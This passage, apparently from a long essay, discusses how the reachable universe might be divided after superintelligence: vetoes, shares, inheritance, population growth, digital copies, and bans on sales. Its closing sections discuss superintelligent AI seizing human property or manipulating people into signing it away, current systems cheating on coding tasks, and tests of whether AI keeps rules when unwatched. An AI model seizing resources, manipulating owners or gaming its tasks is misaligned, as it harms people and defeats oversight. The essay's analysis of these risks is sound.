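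Another reader objected to handing large parts of the universe to fanatics, religious or secular. A defender of the scenario replied that the bans could include a right to leave, and that the most likely alternative was an all-out struggle over whose values would win. People once fought wars over religion, and agreeing to tolerate each other has worked better than most other arrangements. The defender also doubted that settlers would keep exactly the same dogma for more than a few hundred or a few thousand years.

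Past religions changed partly because parents couldn't control what their children believed. One participant pointed out that a believer could now tell an AI assistant to keep him faithful, and that others might copy him to prove their loyalty. The defender expected this to affect only a small part of the universe. A further rule might stop people from binding themselves forever unless they understood what they were giving up.

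This worry seems more serious than the defender allows. A right to leave protects people who want to leave, but an owner with advanced AI might raise people, or design digital minds, who never want to. The defender agreed that a rule against brainwashing would be harder to write than a ban on slavery. Even the bans depend on AI systems good enough at philosophy to define them. The scenario acknowledges that building such systems may be very difficult and that the problem deserved more careful thought than it received.

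Someone who wants to leave needs transport and somewhere to go, and the nearest large galaxy to ours is 2.5 million light years away. A digital mind could travel as a signal, but only if its owner let it use a transmitter and someone at the other end agreed to run it. A share of resources outside the owner's control would make the right to leave much more useful. Other owners would be slow to help, because news of cruelty could take a long time to reach them. Forethought makes a similar point about how long it could take for news of a cheat to reach everyone who might trade with him.

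### Rights and vetoes

Rights can fill several of these gaps. A right against torture protects each person in the actual outcome, so neither good prospects beforehand nor a larger total can justify violating it. It also protects people who had no baseline and own nothing. Adding it to the Pareto test means that the eight billion people who gain can't disregard the people they create, and adding it to a guaranteed share limits what owners may do with their galaxies.

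Sen's result means that rights will sometimes prevent a change that everyone wants. Prude and Lewd could get around this with a contract in which Prude promised to read the book and Lewd promised not to. Enforcing it would require someone to monitor Prude's reading, which is a good reason not to enforce such contracts. If people can't waive any of their rights, they lose some deals that they would freely accept, but if they can waive all of them, a super-persuader might talk them into slavery. It seems sensible to let people waive the right to choose whether to read a book, but not the right to leave.

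Giving each person a veto over the whole future would go further, but it would block nearly everything. If each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing a plan, about 8,000 would refuse. For an even chance of unanimous agreement, each person's chance of refusing would have to be below about one in 11.5 billion. Anyone could also refuse until they were offered more. The legal scholar Barbara Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011) that some principles against risking serious harm "would rule out all action" if we applied them to ordinary life. Driving to work, for example, puts strangers at risk without their agreement.

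A universal veto also favours whatever happens by default. One refusal is enough to prevent the launch of superintelligence if launching it requires everyone's consent, or to let a race continue if stopping it requires everyone's consent.

A narrower veto, over only what others do to one's own body, mind and share, blocks much less. A person can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having one. But this veto can't settle whether to go ahead with a launch that might kill everyone, because nobody can opt out of that risk. Either one person's refusal stops the launch for all eight billion people, or others decide for her. Häggström wants a solid majority in favor, but if that were two-thirds of humanity, about 2.7 billion people would still face a risk they had not accepted.

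## Who gets a share, and can the share last?

A rule that gives everyone a share needs a list of recipients, but new people keep arriving. Dividing 20 billion galaxies among eight billion people gives 2.5 each only if no one is added to the list after a particular day. A worldwide vote on launching superintelligence would avoid this problem, because only people alive at the time could take part.

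### Who is on the list

About 360,000 babies are born every day, so whatever cutoff date governments choose, many children will miss it by a few hours. Whether that is unfair depends on why people have shares. If a share is compensation for the risk of the launch, it makes sense to close the list soon afterwards, since someone conceived fifty years later was never in danger. But if people have equal shares because nobody made the stars, someone born in the year 3000 has as good a claim as anyone alive today, and the non-identity problem doesn't weaken that claim.

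A launch that could kill every human could kill animals too, so the argument from risk seems to cover them. Yet counting them as equal claimants would have strange results. Perhaps ten quintillion (10¹⁹) insects are alive at any time, and if a galaxy has 100 billion stars, an equal division would give every insect and every human about 200 stars. Animals also can't manage or defend a share, so a trustee would have to do it for them. A floor suits them better, because a cow's need for pasture and protection from cruelty doesn't grow with the number of galaxies.

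Digital minds might be able to manage a share and ask for one. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that some of them might be sentient or have other grounds for moral or political status, but that human norms won't always fit beings so different from us. Excluding conscious beings could create a vast class of people who own nothing, while including unconscious programs could give most of the universe to machines that can't enjoy it. Research on consciousness might reduce the risk of both mistakes, but it couldn't settle whether a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human should hold one share or a million. There would also be an argument for giving more than one share to a super-beneficiary, a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources than a human does.

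### Dividing once or dividing again

Suppose governments close the list and let people leave their shares to their children. A couple with 2.5 galaxies each and four children leaves 1.25 to each child. If this pattern continues for ten generations, with each child marrying someone who has the same holdings, each descendant ends up with about 240 million stars. In a family where every couple has one child, each descendant ends up with 2,560 galaxies, about a million times as much. An equal division among the living can become this unequal even if nobody buys or sells anything. If medicine cures ageing, hardly anyone will inherit, and people born later will depend on gifts from people who may never die.

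The alternative is to divide everything again as the population grows, so that a newborn always gets as much as anyone else. This treats generations equally, but nobody's share is strictly guaranteed. Eight billion people with one eight-billionth each already own everything, so the next birth has to reduce somebody's fraction. If a couple has ten children, nearly all of what those children receive also comes from strangers' shares.

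Thomas Jefferson would probably have preferred to divide the shares again. In a letter quoted by Forethought, he told James Madison that "The earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law naturally expires after 19 years. *How to Make the Future Better* applies the idea of expiry to new laws and institutions, which would lapse unless people renewed them, perhaps every 20 years. The period could also depend on how much computation has been done, since fast digital minds might live through centuries in one calendar year.

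According to the essay, temporary rules are especially suitable for space resources because nobody yet has the wisdom to decide how to use them. Its example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

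Jefferson's argument depends on each generation dying and making room for the next. If people stop ageing, the first owners will still be there at every renewal. They may outnumber the newcomers for a long time, and could use their majority to vote to keep everything.

### Growth outruns the speed of light

A population growing 1% a year, slightly above today's rate, doubles about every 70 years. After 1,000 years it would be about 21,000 times as large, or 168 trillion people. Each person's equal share of the reachable galaxies would fall from 2.5 galaxies, or 250 billion stars, to about 12 million stars.

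| Population growth per year | Growth in claimants over 1,000 years | Equal share after 1,000 years | Time until the share is one star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.7-fold | 92 billion stars | 26,000 years |
| 1% | 21,000-fold | 12 million stars | 2,600 years |
| 2% | 400-million-fold | 630 stars | 1,300 years |
| 3% | 7-trillion-fold | 0.04 of a star | 890 years |

These figures are generous because they count galaxies that nobody could have reached yet. After 1,000 years, even a probe travelling at the speed of light would be only 1,000 light years away. The space within that distance of the Sun contains something like 15 million stars, so there would be over ten million people for every star within reach.

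Faster probes can't solve this, because the space people can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the years 1,000 and 2,000, the reachable sphere would become eight times as large, while a population growing by 1% a year would become 21,000 times as large. After *t* years, the sphere grows by a fraction of about 3/*t* a year, which is 3% in year 100, 1% in year 300 and 0.3% in year 1,000. A population growing by 1% a year therefore outpaces the fastest possible expansion after about 300 years. At 0.1% a year this takes about 3,000 years, and any constant growth rate above zero eventually exceeds the sphere's. The real limits are tighter, because our galaxy is a fairly flat disc surrounded by mostly empty space, and the reachable resources are finite.

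Saving resources for later generations may therefore give each of their members very little. Under the proposal to allocate space in shells 1,000 light years thick, the second shell has seven times the volume of the first sphere. If people divided it 1,000 years later, after the population had grown by 1% a year, each person would get about 1/3,000 of the volume each person got in the first round.

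The population may not grow like this. The United Nations expects it to peak in the 2080s at a little over ten billion, which would still leave an equal share of about two galaxies. But that forecast assumes people die. If nobody died and each couple had two children every century, the population would double about once a century. Whether dilution matters therefore depends on how many children people would want if they had unlimited time to have them, and on whether societies would accept a limit on births.

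*Superintelligence 18*, from the same series of commentaries on Bostrom's book as *Superintelligence 8*, discusses a future in which humans live off meagre savings or state subsidies and generally can't afford the anti-ageing medicine that others enjoy. It describes this future as possible but not especially likely. According to the commentary, biological humans will probably do well if they own some capital, don't lose too much of it to theft or clever manoeuvres, and don't let their population grow too much.

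### A person who copies herself

Digital people could multiply far faster than biological people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can quickly and easily make exact copies of itself if hardware is available, and that factories can produce hardware rapidly too.

Suppose every person gets an equal share, and one digital woman and each of her copies make another copy every day. After 33 days there are more than 8.5 billion of her, and together they hold over half of everything. She wouldn't have to keep the copies running, because she could start a million on the day of the count and archive all but one the day after. An equal basic income has the same weakness. With enough digital minds receiving it, the largest affordable payment would be too small to buy a human's food. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that societies would have to adapt the human freedom to reproduce before extending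 it to digital minds.

One proposed remedy is to count a person and all her copies as a single claimant. This works well on the first day, when the copies are nearly identical. Fifty years later, one might be a composer on Mars and another might have a family in a different star system, and they might disagree about what to do with their galaxy. If they still count as one claimant, each has a much weaker claim than an unrelated stranger. If they count as separate people once they have grown apart, anyone can still multiply her claims by copying herself and waiting.

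She could also evade the rule by making slightly altered copies, or new minds that share all her aims. A defender of the single-claimant rule replies that forcing one's values on offspring would violate their rights. But someone who designs a mind from scratch may not need to force any values on it.

Splitting a person's share among their copies is more robust. If someone with 2.5 galaxies makes 999 copies, the original and each copy get 250 million stars, and nobody else loses anything. The same rule could cover altered copies and new minds if their creators had to provide for them, so no court would have to decide how similar two minds must be to count as one. Votes could be split the same way.

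Splitting an owner's share among their copies protects everyone except the copies. A reckless owner could create so many that each had almost nothing, and none of them would have agreed to it. It would help if the law required anyone creating a person to first set aside enough for that person to live on. This rule would be harsh on human parents who had lost their shares, so it would need exceptions.

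Better inspection could settle whether any of these rules can be enforced, since a hidden server full of unregistered people would defeat all of them. How much a creator owes the person they create is a moral question, and human parents have never had to answer it with resources as large as stars to share.

### Should people be able to sell?

AI 2040 would let people sell their claims in space, but it considers making them wait first, which it describes as somewhat paternalistic. One critic would permanently ban such sales, including indirect ones such as using a share as collateral or leasing it for a thousand years. American law already stops people from signing away their Social Security benefits and most pension rights, and from selling their organs.

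People who favor allowing sales object that a ban blocks trades that would help both sides. Someone who wants to spend her life in a village on Earth may have no use for a galaxy and might happily exchange it for a house by the sea. A complete ban would also prevent the preservers from trading with the builders for the Milky Way. A compromise might let people swap stars only for an equal number of stars elsewhere. The preservers could then acquire the Milky Way without changing anyone's total holdings, but the villager still couldn't trade her galaxy for a house.

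Whether letting people sell their galaxies freely would concentrate ownership depends on the price. If buyers spent all of the world's $450 trillion of wealth on the galaxies, they could pay an average of $22,500 per galaxy, or about $56,000 for one person's share. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario doubted that Earth would have enough money to buy out more than a small minority, even if most people cared only a little about their part of the universe. People who receive a dividend of $1.6 million a year would also have little reason to sell for $56,000. But if people sold their galaxies for $250 each, about 1% of the world's present wealth would buy them all. Much therefore depends on how desperate the sellers are and how well they understand what they are selling.

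The critic compares letting people sell their shares freely to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people sold their stakes in state companies cheaply and a few men ended up in control. In 1992 the Russian government began giving almost every citizen a voucher that they could exchange for shares or sell. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold that year, so many people needed cash.

The resale of vouchers was only part of what went wrong. Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova had favoured rapid privatisation, but in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they put much of the blame on managers and controlling shareholders who enriched themselves at their companies' expense. Courts and regulators were too weak to stop them. Separately from the voucher scheme, the government also sold control of some of its largest companies cheaply to well-connected buyers.

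A ban on selling shares would not have helped someone whose company had been looted. Similarly, a person could keep an unsellable title to a galaxy while the firm that ran the probes took everything the galaxy produced. The Russian example supports the critic's fear about where wealth ends up, but it is at least as good an argument for strong courts as for a ban on sales.

The ban would also make the resources hard to use. The critic suggests that people could have their share mined and the output sent home, but most would need a contract with a company to do this. A thousand-year lease on Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would expire before the first probe had covered 0.05 per cent of the distance. Any contract long enough to be useful would in effect be a sale. A ban seems more practical for sunlight in the solar system, where companies could rent a share for a few years at a time.

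A law could also make only part of each share unsellable. Someone who sold 99% of an equal share would still have 2.5 billion stars, enough for nearly anything she might want for herself. Such a law would protect sellers from their own mistakes, but buyers could still accumulate 99% of the universe. People who fear the power that would give buyers have more reason to want a complete ban, or to leave most of space unallocated until later rounds. But the winners of the first round could use what they had won to improve themselves and win the second. The critic accepts that the rules would have to adjust for this.

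Governments could gather some evidence by giving people tradable claims to something smaller, such as land on the Moon, and recording how many sell, at what price and whether they later regret it. If hardly anyone sold cheaply, the case for banning sales would be weaker. People would still disagree about whether to let adults make a sale that most sellers regret.

### Would superintelligence respect the claim?

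All of this assumes that somebody enforces the rules. In January 2026, Simon Lermen argued that human property rights would not survive superintelligence. He said property depends on someone with enough power to defend it, and a government can't enforce the records in its database against anyone stronger than itself. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had the stronger army. Lermen asks why a superintelligent AI would hand the universe to humans, who might later replace it, when it could keep everything for itself.

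He doesn't think a more law-abiding AI would help much. It could find a legally binding way to get people to sign their property away. If there were many AI systems, they might respect one another's property to avoid fighting, but humans would have no part in that agreement. And an AI that really cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

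Scott Alexander replied that the survival of property is one of several possibilities worth considering. He agrees that humans get nothing if the AI has hostile aims, and that an AI devoted to the general good might redistribute everything. But companies now try to make their AI follow a written specification. Alexander expects future specifications to keep telling AI to serve its users, obey the law and defer to some kind of board, which would eventually include the government. A chief executive who tried to make the AI personally loyal instead would face objections from safety staff, shareholders and officials. If AI followed such a specification, society after superintelligence would develop from the society before it. Money could keep its value, partly because the people in charge are rich and partly because there would be too little time for a revolution.

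Others in the discussion objected that current systems cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't absorbed their specifications. Alexander answered that he wasn't claiming today's methods work, only that if humanity survives, it may be because developers got this kind of method to work. A harder objection is that a whole company might turn its AI against the rest of the world, in which case the safety staff and shareholders Alexander relies on would be on the company's side.

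Lermen's point about a caring AI is a stronger reason to doubt that present fortunes will last than to doubt that equal shares will. Such an AI might ignore who owned which company in 2026 and still give each person 2.5 galaxies. A guaranteed share could outlast today's property law, but only if something powerful is willing to honour it.

Humanity's share could also shrink even if existing property rights were fully respected. Some people propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they have something to lose if law and order break down. Suppose they start with 1% of all assets and earn 10% a year, while humans earn 5%. After 99 years, the AI systems would own half of everything, and the human fraction would keep shrinking, even though humans had become over a hundred times richer. Guaranteeing humanity's share would then require regular transfers from AI systems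 to humans.

Researchers can test whether AI systems keep to their rules when breaking them would benefit the systems and nobody seems to be watching. Good results would support Alexander, but they would come from systems that humans could still overpower. Lermen's argument is about systems too powerful for that, and if one of them broke its rules in the first real test, humans might not be able to run another.

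*Introducing Plan A* describes one way a trustworthy AI could act as an enforcer on Earth. Once people are very certain that AI systems share their aims, perhaps around 2040, governments hand an AI what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents still make day-to-day decisions, but the AI controls the nuclear weapons and refuses to help with a coup. An AI in that position could presumably protect people's shares as well.

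### A guard on every probe

An enforcer on Earth could do little to protect the owner of a distant galaxy, because news of a seizure would travel slowly. Punishing the thief would take a lot of resources, so the owners of nearby galaxies would each have reason to leave it to someone else. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, which Forethought published in August 2026, therefore proposes preventing violations on the spot. The name comes from Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property, enforces contracts and does nothing else.

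Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent guard, which would keep enough power to overrule anyone in the new colony. It would monitor large industrial projects and the creation of other superintelligent systems, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It could also check that people kept their promises to distant trading partners, and possibly collect taxes for public goods such as defence against aliens.

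The guards would also address dangers other than theft. Colonies might waste the energy of whole stars in a race to claim more stars. Some might create suffering on an astronomical scale. If physics allows it, one might trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Even if only one star system in a trillion went badly wrong, the reachable galaxies would contain two billion such systems.

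A guard that nobody can overpower would also be an ideal tool for a tyrant. Forethought says we shouldn't trust any present government with such a system, and would probably oppose its own proposal if engineers couldn't give strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow code. If all the guards were identical, one flaw could affect every colony at once. Using different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was faulty.

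The guards would also lock in whatever division of resources they were told to protect. If a few people had already bought most of the galaxies, the guards would defend those purchases against everyone else for billions of years. Forethought wants people to reflect carefully before settling the code, and would let legitimate authorities update it later, for instance after a universal vote. But a person with a trillion copies might demand a trillion votes, and a vote that included Andromeda would take at least five million years, because the announcement would have to travel there and the votes would have to travel back.

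Engineers could settle part of this dispute by finding out whether they can prove that a superintelligent system will stay within its instructions. Physicists could find out whether vacuum decay is possible, since the case for such intrusive surveillance is much weaker if no colony can destroy the others. Neither answer would settle how much freedom is worth giving up to prevent torture in a galaxy that nobody else will ever visit.

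Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Most of the people who ever live might live after that, free of surveillance but with nobody to stop a cruel ruler. Someone on Earth who owned one of those distant galaxies would no longer have anyone to enforce her claim, but by then nothing the galaxy produced could reach her.
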